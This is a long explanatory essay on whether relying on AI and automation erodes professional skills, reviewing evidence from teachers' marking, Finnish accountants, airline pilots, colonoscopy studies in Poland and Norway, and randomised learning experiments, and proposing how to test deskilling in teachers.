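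The paper also calls feedback a professional craft that, in Moore's summary (*Future of Feedback in the Age of GenAI*, 2026), takes practice and development. It warns of "stagnation" in educators' skill, which is milder than deskilling. A lecturer whose feedback is as good as it was five years ago has lost no skill, but she might have improved had she kept writing it herself. Testing her before and after she adopts AI would show no decline, so to detect stagnation, researchers would have to compare her with similar colleagues who went on marking.

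Winstone also says that marking tells teachers about their own teaching, because it shows where students are struggling and so which explanations failed. She told Times Higher Education that people very rarely discuss the loss of this information. It differs from a loss of skill, because a superb marker who stopped reading essays would lose track of how this year's class was doing within weeks, but could find out again by reading the next set.

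Winstone and colleagues accept some uses of AI. A university student may have a different lecturer for every module, so no lecturer sees all the comments she has received. AI could track those comments over several years and identify the recurring messages. *AI could undermine meaningful learning unless feedback stays rooted in connection*, the University of Surrey's press release for the paper, adds that some students may find it less intimidating to try out an idea with AI. In both cases, the lecturer can still read the student's work.

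### Judgement and the trained eye

Gert Biesta, a Dutch philosopher of education, sees a teacher's judgement as more than accurate assessment. Wheeler (2025), in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, explains that Biesta draws on Aristotle's *phronesis*, a practical wisdom that rests on experience and ethics. Biesta holds that education has several purposes: to give pupils knowledge and skills, to bring them into a society's ways of doing things, and to help them become people who think for themselves. These purposes can conflict. If a boy's best piece of the year ignored the question, a comment that only explains his low mark may teach him not to risk an idea of his own, so the teacher has to decide which purpose matters more for him at that point.

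Biesta has also argued that teachers acquire this wisdom by making such judgements and by studying how other teachers make them. If so, a tool that settles the easy cases and the hard ones also deprives teachers of practice in judging. His argument doesn't establish how many essays a teacher needs to judge, or whether discussing ten difficult ones with a colleague would give her the same practice.

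Wheeler fears that teachers will become overseers who approve what a system has produced. He admits that human judgement can be biased and inconsistent, but says that teachers can be held to account for it through discussion and revision. Teachers differ less from LLMs in this respect than from older scoring programs, because an LLM can also give reasons for a mark and change it when challenged, but the teacher must still answer to the pupil.

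Experienced teachers often make a simpler claim, that reading many essays improves their judgement of writing. In Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026), an English teacher with 20 years' experience calls the hours spent assessing and responding to pupils' work "my richest source of professional development". The teacher reads the first class's essays while later classes are still writing theirs, and changes the instructions if the early essays have gone wrong. An opinion piece in Education Week (2026) compares marking to an athlete's training, most of which happens outside competition. By this analogy, teachers who left marking to a machine would lose skill, as athletes would if they stopped training.

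The comparison assumes that marking resembles good training. Coaches design drills to improve a particular ability and stop before exhaustion makes the practice useless, but a pile of 120 essays is not designed to improve the teacher who marks it. Old (2026), in *Deskilling Teachers Part 3*, accepts that teachers learn from feedback from experience, but denies that heavy workloads and stress are necessary or useful for that learning.

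What people learn from experience depends on the feedback they get. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it becomes reliable only where the work has regular patterns and people find out how their judgements turned out. If a teacher decides that a pupil can't order an argument and teaches him how, she can see from his next essay whether she was right. But if she gives 12 to an essay that deserved 14, she may never find out unless a colleague marks it too. Teachers who mark alone for years may therefore improve more at diagnosing pupils' problems than at scoring essays.

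### Claims that a study could test

The claim about diagnostic knowledge is perhaps the easiest to test. Researchers could compare teachers who read a set of essays with teachers who saw only an AI summary, asking both groups to name the most common mistake and predict which pupils will repeat it.

A summary might do well in such a test. A teacher who commented on *But my students like written comments*, a blog post by the assessment company No More Marking, had worked through 28 handwritten scripts with Claude. It pointed out that one pupil had improved markedly over two assignments, which the teacher hadn't noticed. This is one anecdote, but tired readers miss things, and software can compare every essay with the pupil's last one.

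A teacher also does not have to read every essay to learn what a class has misunderstood. Suppose twelve pupils in a class of thirty misread a scene, and she reads ten essays chosen at random. She has about an 88% chance of seeing the mistake at least three times. If only one pupil misread the scene, she has a one in three chance of reading his essay. A sample would give her most of what she needs to plan the next lesson, but she would know much less about individual pupils.

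She could also read every essay herself and have AI write only the comments. No More Marking argues that written comments aren't worth the time they take, and that AI could free teachers to analyse weaknesses and plan how to address them. If reading takes four of the ten minutes she spends on each essay, this would save her twelve of her twenty hours. But she would lose whatever she learns from finding the right words for a pupil, which Winstone and colleagues would count as part of the craft.

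The test of marking skill is how well a teacher marks, unassisted, essays whose marks experts have agreed. The usual objection to the idea that marking builds this skill is that much of it is repetitive and done when people are tired. Correcting a fiftieth missing apostrophe probably teaches a teacher little. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that a lecturer who reads fifty 1,500-word essays and writes 200 words on each processes 85,000 words, nearly the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Jakcsiova (2025), in *They Want You To Read Their Work*, lists "correction fatigue", subjectivity and bias among the problems of marking.

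*A Tripartite Feedback Framework for AI-Assisted Assessment of Complex Reports* (2026) separates feedback on structure and presentation from checks on factual content and from critical evaluation. Using this division, a teacher might give the routine parts to AI and keep the evaluation. But she often reaches the evaluation by doing the routine parts. A wandering paragraph, for example, is a structural fault that may also be the first sign that the pupil misunderstood the play. How much of this practice she can give up without harm is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a veteran and a beginner.

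When experienced teachers disagree about a mark, for example by giving the same essay 12 and 16, researchers have to decide what the standard is before they can say that anyone's marks have moved away from it. They can use the average of a panel, but a teacher who departs from the panel may have good reasons. This limits what a marking test can measure, but it doesn't affect the diagnostic claim, since a teacher can understand why an essay went wrong without agreeing with anyone about its mark.

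A teacher who edits AI-drafted feedback still exercises judgement if she compares the draft with the essay, because she has to decide whether each comment suits the pupil. But some teachers will only check that the draft reads well. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI marks could show whether teachers do more than that.

Critics also expect AI to make lessons and comments generic. Researchers could test this for comments by asking judges to match each one to its essay, without telling them whether a teacher or an AI wrote it. The University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research* describes a 2025 study by Kashiha in which lecturers and ChatGPT commented on similar areas of student writing. ChatGPT's comments were broader, while the lecturers' were more targeted and put the important points first.

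Human feedback can be generic too. The Edutopia teacher, who refuses to let AI evaluate pupils' work, saves time by pasting in stock comments. In *Can automation make feedback feel more human?*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) interviewed students and markers at King's Business School in London about a partly automated system. Students often found the feedback personal because it referred to their own answers and to the criteria. The markers knew that this depended on shared rubrics, editable templates and room for their own discretion. So standard components needn't make feedback impersonal, and how specific AI comments are will depend on the tool and the teacher's instructions. The objection that AI feedback is generic rests on facts that may change with each new model.

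The claim about relationships is partly conceptual. HERDSA's *Why We Still Need Teachers*, an essay from an Australasian society for higher education, draws on the philosophers Axel Honneth and Robert Brandom to argue that good feedback involves mutual recognition, in which the student sees that another person has taken her effort seriously and recognises the teacher in turn. If recognition has to come from a person, better automated comments couldn't replace it. A commenter on the biblioracle newsletter reported that students, asked about AI feedback, almost unanimously wondered why they should care about their writing if teachers didn't care enough to read it.

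Pupils can get recognition without written comments on their essays, though. A teacher who saves twelve hours could spend some of them talking to pupils, which might do more for the relationship than a written comment. Surveys and usage records can help show whether teachers do this or whether schools give them another class instead. Researchers could test the effect on pupils by measuring how much pupils write and revise when they know that a person, a machine or both will read their work.

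How quickly pupils get feedback might matter more to them than who wrote it. The Edutopia teacher has almost 200 pupils and can take weeks to return a set of essays with individual remarks. By then, a pupil may have forgotten what he was trying to say, so a slightly worse comment the next morning could be more useful. In *Should faculty use AI for feedback and assessment?*, jstrainor doubts this and guesses that students would choose a little accurate feedback over a lot of quick feedback. More feedback is also not necessarily better for learning, according to the manifesto. Neither claim is evidence of how much pupils learn, and measuring that takes a classroom trial.

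The last claim is that new teachers who use AI from the start never learn to mark. A year-long randomised experiment with trainees could test it. Old's objection is strongest here. A trainee marking 120 essays alone may repeat the same misjudgement 120 times, which harms the pupils. She might learn faster from thirty essays if she marked each one first, compared her mark with an expert's or a reliable tool's, and had to explain the difference. This objection supports giving trainees less marking but better practice, not giving them the software without the practice.

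## Before-and-after studies of accountants, pilots and endoscopists

Researchers rarely get to test how professionals perform without a tool both before and after they come to rely on it. Colonoscopy has offered the best opportunity so far, because clinics already record how often each doctor finds a growth. The best-known studies of accountants and pilots had no comparable records to draw on, but they give a clearer idea of what people forget and why they don't notice.

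### Accountants who lost their software

A fixed asset is something a company uses for years, such as a building or a van. Accountants write off part of its cost each year, which they call depreciation. In Finland, a company can write off one amount in its own accounts and another for tax. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it grows from year to year and becomes very hard to trace.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company that had handed this work to specialised software. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the software calculated the figures for both purposes and filled in a copy of the tax form. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense. The 2018 paper reports that the company used it for over a decade, but a fuller account by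 the same team, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), gives the dates as 2008 to 2015. Managers then replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole company on one platform.

The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. One of them, who had 15 years at the company and had done the work by hand before 2008, was no longer sure how to do it. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. The old software had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. The company had to pay the software's makers to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports.

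For seven years, nothing had gone wrong that might have revealed the accountants' loss of skill. Queries from the tax agency, once a routine part of the job, had almost stopped. When one arrived, the software had usually prepared an answer for an accountant to copy and paste. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. The company had made one person responsible for following changes in tax law and teaching the others. One accountant recalled tuning out of these sessions because the software would handle any changes. Managers never checked what the staff still knew, and the one person who had kept up with the law left soon after the company decided to drop the software.

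The accountant who stopped paying attention had never managed fixed assets by hand, so she had never learned the skill, a problem known as never-skilling. She and her more experienced colleague both struggled with the same task after 2015, and their employer had not known that either of them would.

To rebuild their skills, the accountants opened old client files in an offline copy of the software, moved its tax form into Excel and tried to reproduce its figures. They also studied tax law and wrote manuals for each other. The company ran workshops on sample cases and made outside training, previously optional, compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Only the veteran was relearning something she had once known, so the recovery doesn't show how quickly a lost skill comes back.

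This evidence comes from interviews and from the mistakes that surfaced. Nobody tested the accountants before 2008 or after 2015, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three people at the company who had worked with both systems. Poor planning also caused some of the trouble. Managers didn't know how much the old software did, and a complete list of its functions might have prevented the missing allocations. It is also unclear whether the company should have maintained the skill. The team's own manager valued the know-how it had regained, but thought profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". Seven years of saved time may have been worth two difficult years of relearning, but neither paper quantifies either.

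### Pilots with the automation switched off

The accountants had forgotten how to reason through a case, which is a different skill from typing figures into a form. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these two kinds of skill separately in pilots. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three levels of help. In the first, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In the second, the pilots flew by hand but could follow the flight director, a display that calculates where to point the aircraft. In the third, they had neither and had to work everything out from the basic instruments. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted how often pilots strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

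Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that even the pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without a map display, some lost track of where they were. They also had difficulty deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A pilot without these aids has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

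Casner and colleagues tested each pilot's skills only once, so they couldn't measure a decline. Navigating without a map is also harder than following a display, so even a well-practiced pilot would make more mistakes at it. Their better evidence is that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. This fits the idea that people keep these skills by following what the automation does, although the inattentive pilots may already have been weaker navigators.

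Hand-flying skills can also decline. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Physical skills may last longer than mental ones, but they also seem to need some practice.

The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in January 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and issued further advice on manual flying in 2017. Bainbridge proposed much the same for plant operators in 1983. Casner's results suggest that how pilots practice matters. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps following the flight director practices handling the controls, while the computer still determines where the aircraft should go. A teacher who rewrites an AI's comments in her own words but accepts its explanation of what went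 wrong in the essay gets similarly limited practice.

### Measuring what an endoscopist finds

An endoscopist performing a colonoscopy passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well she does this is the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma ÷ all her colonoscopies

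If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 57 of 200 patients, her detection rate is 28.5%. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one.

The rate matters because it varies widely among endoscopists and is linked to their patients' risk of cancer. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite a study of 136 American doctors whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. European and American professional societies set a minimum rate of 25% for screening.

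The rate also depends on the patients. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a doctor's rate can fall because their patients are younger. AI tools for colonoscopy analyse the video as the doctor views it and mark suspected growths on the screen. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which these tools raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

### Detection falls in Poland

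Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used these unassisted examinations to test whether the doctors' own performance had changed. It compared the three months before the AI arrived with three months afterwards, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures while the doctors got used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years' experience.

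Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio, which let them adjust for patients' age and sex. The odds are the number of examinations with an adenoma for each one without. They were 0.40 before (226 to 569) and 0.29 afterwards (145 to 503). After adjustment, the later odds were 0.69 times the earlier ones, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

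The study's timing is a serious problem because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The later patients were a little younger and more often male. The adjustment for age divided patients only into those under 60 and those over, and the clinics had recorded no reason for the examination for more than a third of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups probably remain. Doctors in busier clinics may also have hurried, and she points out that nobody reported how long they spent looking.

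The examinations done with AI in the same months give a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. If doctors with AI find at least as much as they did before it, other things being equal, then, leaving chance aside, something other than lost skill, such as a change in patients, must explain at least 3.1 points of the 6.0-point drop. Lost skill can explain at most 2.9.

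Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that unassisted doctors in earlier trials had also got worse through exposure to AI, which would have made the tools look more useful than they are. On this view, the Polish doctors had become so much less vigilant that the AI only partly made up for it. The study can't show which explanation is right, because no clinic without AI took patients from the same waiting lists.

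Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good run to be followed by a more ordinary one. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, and the two clinics with the lowest rates fell least. Among doctors, the group with the higher starting rate also fell more. The rate for five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

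Even if the doctors got worse, they may not have lost any ability. Nineteen doctors did 734 examinations with AI in the period analysed, about 39 each, although they would also have used it in the excluded early procedures and on screening patients. That seems too little to wear away a skill built up over 28 years, and a lapse of attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the tool become less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was marking the screen. A doctor who has learned to wait for a marker might still find the adenoma if someone reminded her to search for it.

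In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This shift could be worthwhile, but the Polish study did not measure those other tasks. The letter recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that no remedy for deskilling has yet been established.

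In reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, similarly concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of these three phases. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 procedures.

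The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) measuring 5 mm or more. They used this measure because the national register already includes it and no laboratory has to confirm what the growth was.

| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
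| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.34 |

The less experienced doctors found clearly more with AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep some of this gain once the AI was gone, but there was no reliable sign that they had. The odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, was 1.03, or almost no change. The group's raw detection rate did rise from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it was removed, but two doctors whose rates had always been fairly high did more than half of the examinations in that last phase, while three others did 25 or fewer each.

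The experienced doctors did no better with AI and only slightly worse after it. A change in their mix of patients could by itself account for about half of the drop from 28.3% to 27.2%. In the last phase, fewer patients had come for surveillance, a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and these patients are much more likely than others to have another polyp.

### Why the two studies might differ

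The two studies' results could be compatible, even though only one reported a significant decline. For an experienced Norwegian doctor who started at 28.3%, the odds ratio interval of 0.76 to 1.12 means a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two. The Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true decline of two to five points would fit both. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance alone would produce odds ratios at least this far apart about 7% of the time.

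The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline. By a simple calculation, it had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a five-point fall among the experienced doctors, but only a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. Among the less experienced doctors, the chance of detecting even a five-point fall was below a half. A three-point fall would matter because, if the link between detection and cancer holds, a fall of that size in the adenoma detection rate would go with about a 9% higher risk of cancer.

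The two studies also used different measures, with the Polish one including adenomas under 5 mm and the Norwegian one excluding them. Most of the extra growths found with AI are small, and an inattentive doctor probably misses small growths first. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. So experienced doctors in both countries might have missed a few more small growths after using AI while still finding the larger ones.

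Pedersen and colleagues put more emphasis on when the doctors worked without AI. The Polish doctors still had it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had lost it altogether. If the problem is a habit of waiting for the AI's marker, using the tool on some days would maintain that habit, while a doctor who lost the tool would soon have to search properly again. A short dip after the AI was removed might then disappear in an average over the whole last phase. Researchers could check this by plotting detection against the number of examinations since removal.

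It also matters whether the doctors relied on the tool. The experienced Norwegians found no more with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it or used it half-heartedly. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose a skill because of it, so this group may be a weak test of deskilling.

Over a longer period, doctors also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The less experienced Norwegians were in their last phase about two years after they started, on average, and ordinary practice in that time could have improved their skills enough to hide some harm caused by AI. The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced and the better detectors improved. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls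 the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to have improved anyway.

Together, the studies suggest that AI is unlikely to cause a loss as large as six points among experienced endoscopists in general. The Polish figure probably partly reflects a change in patients, and the Norwegian estimate is much closer to zero. A loss of two or three points is still quite possible, as is no loss at all. To narrow the range, researchers would need to give AI to some doctors and withhold it from others during the same months.

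### Designing the same test for teachers

The biggest problem in the colonoscopy research is that endoscopists examine different patients. A study of marking could avoid this by giving every teacher the same essays. Researchers could prepare two sets of equal difficulty, with marks agreed by a panel, and have half the teachers start with one set and half with the other. If the teachers' unassisted marks were further from the panel's on the second set, an unusual class couldn't explain the change.

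Exam reforms and end-of-year tiredness could also explain a change in teachers' marking after a school adopts an AI tool. To account for this, researchers could give the tool to a random half of the schools immediately and to the rest a year later, testing teachers in both groups at the same times. They would need many teachers, since having each one mark more essays would not make up for having too few. Among the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three found more after working with AI and three found less, so a different six might have produced a different average.

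Researchers could also test the teachers twice after they have used the tool, first while they still have it for their other classes, as in Poland, and again some weeks after it is taken away, as in Norway. A teacher who marks badly only in the first test has probably got into the habit of relying on the tool, while one who marks badly in both has more likely lost some skill.

The findings on pilots are a reason to test teachers on more than the marks they give. A teacher might still write clear, kind comments while getting worse at working out why a paragraph loses focus, so the test should also ask for her diagnosis. The accountants were slow to discover what they had stopped doing, even with a tax agency to tell them, and a teacher has no such agency to tell her that half her class has misread a scene. A good test would therefore include some essays with an important problem that the rubric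 doesn't mention, to see whether she notices it.

The size of any effect on endoscopists is a poor guide to the size of the effect on teachers. An endoscopist may have only seconds to spot something on live video, and a lapse of attention can make her miss it, whereas a teacher can reread a paragraph. But a teacher often has no equivalent of a laboratory result to correct her, so a drift in her standards might last longer.

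None of the surveys and interviews cited earlier tested how well the same teachers graded without AI before and after they adopted it. Where teachers still do most of their own grading, researchers have time to take the baseline measurement that nobody took at the accounting company.

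## Randomised experiments on what people learn when AI helps

One of the Finnish accountants never learned to manage fixed assets by hand because the software did it for her. Nobody knows how much she would have learned without it, but a randomised experiment can answer that kind of question.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. Each had to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole answer if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

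The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026), even though four of the 26 without AI had run out of time on the second task. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

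The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is less certain than the overall result. A plausible reason for the wider gap is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and fixing them meant learning how it worked. People also need to find errors when they check code that an AI has written, so learning with AI may most weaken the skill they need to supervise it.

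Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
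| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Programmers who asked the AI to explain things scored about as well as those without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, likewise stresses that how people used the assistant affected how much they retained. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those curious enough to ask how the code worked might have scored well anyway.

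The ban on AI was also hard to enforce. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and warnings didn't stop them. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. A training programme that relies on unaided practice could have the same problem.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. The first used fractions, which most adults have come across at school, whereas Trio was new to the programmers. People worked through 12 problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers, and a control group worked alone. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems.

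The people who had lost the AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 73% in the control group, a gap of 0.42 SD. The group that lost the AI also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people had no financial reason to skip a problem rather than guess. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members before the comparison.

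The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions, which disappeared when the AI did. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had lost the AI solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, a gap of 0.19 SD, which is less than half the first estimate. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People who had used AI solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

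The control group had just practised on a run of similar problems, so part of the gap is probably skill they gained. Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have damaged anyone's arithmetic. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Some people may have been annoyed to lose the tool. Participants attempted the final problems as soon as the AI was taken away, so the experiments can't show whether any of these effects would last until the next day.

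In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help from AI. The people who never used it were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Their scores on the earlier test were similar, but that test had only three easy problems and may have missed a difference. The people who asked for hints, and the programmers who asked good questions, may also have been different from the start, so these results don't show that asking for hints is safe.

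### A chatbot with safeguards

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether hints protect learning by assigning nearly a thousand high-school maths pupils in Turkey to three groups. One group practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. The pupils then took an exam without AI.

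Ordinary GPT-4 raised pupils' practice grades by 48% and lowered their exam grades by 17%. These are percentages of the control group's grades, so if pupils without AI had averaged 50 marks in the exam, those who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 would have averaged about 41. The tutor raised practice grades by 127%, and its safeguards largely prevented the drop in exam grades.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a university's AI tutor, warns that this does not prove the safeguarded version improved learning. Pupils using that version more than doubled their practice grades but did no better in the exam than pupils who had never had AI. Good work done with a tool can therefore be a very poor guide to what someone has learned.

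### An experiment in which AI helped

Ordinary ChatGPT doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes in supervised rooms to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any generative AI they liked. In a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About three-quarters of the gain remained a week later. The students also wrote another essay then, without AI, and those who had earlier had access to it wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

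The students' results may differ from the programmers' partly because the two groups had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. Like the programmers, a teacher grading a pile of essays is probably trying to finish.

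Which part of the work the AI replaces may also matter. The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the AI freed time for reading, which is good preparation for a test of facts and concepts. The programmers' AI replaced writing and repairing code, which is how people learn to find errors. If teachers learn to judge essays mainly by judging them, a tool that proposes the mark is more like the programmers' AI.

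Contractor and Reyes also pooled results from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. The results varied widely, and many of the gains came from AI that researchers had set up as a coach. In one experiment cited in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring*, physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active class. These results rule out the general claim that AI prevents learning, but they don't show how people learn when they can let it do their work.

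### Pupils who choose their own tools

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracks the records of 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county over 30 months. It compares changes in pupils' results after they started using AI with changes over the same months among pupils who never used it. The pupils chose whether and when to start, so this is not a randomised experiment.

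After about six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. In the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years' work, the estimated losses reached 24% and 18% respectively, but only among pupils who had used AI for two years or more. A one-afternoon experiment would not detect losses that build up this slowly.

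About 80% of established users finished their homework faster than even the quickest pupils without AI, usually with high marks, which suggests that the AI was doing the homework. Users who still spent as long on homework as other pupils got similar exam results to them. This fits the findings on programmers and fractions, although here too the pupils chose how to use AI.

The fall in monthly exam scores was 1.4 SD, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large for education research. It is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's scores across seven to nine subjects, and such averages have a smaller SD than marks in a single subject. In maths alone, the fall was 0.84 SD. That is still more than four times the 0.19 SD loss that Contractor and Reyes give for Bastani's pupils with ordinary GPT-4, although the two losses are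 close as percentages (22% and 17%).

The evidence that using AI for homework lowered exam scores is stronger than the evidence for how much it lowered them. Some of the fall might have another cause, since a pupil who has lost interest in school may start using AI for homework and also stop revising. This explanation is less likely because users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and drops of this size were very rare in 2022 and 2023 among the many pupils who hadn't yet started using AI. But the time saved on homework was only about 5 or 6% of a pupil's weekly study, which seems too little to lower an exam score by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues think these pupils may also have used AI for other schoolwork, or that pupils may learn more per hour from homework than from other study.

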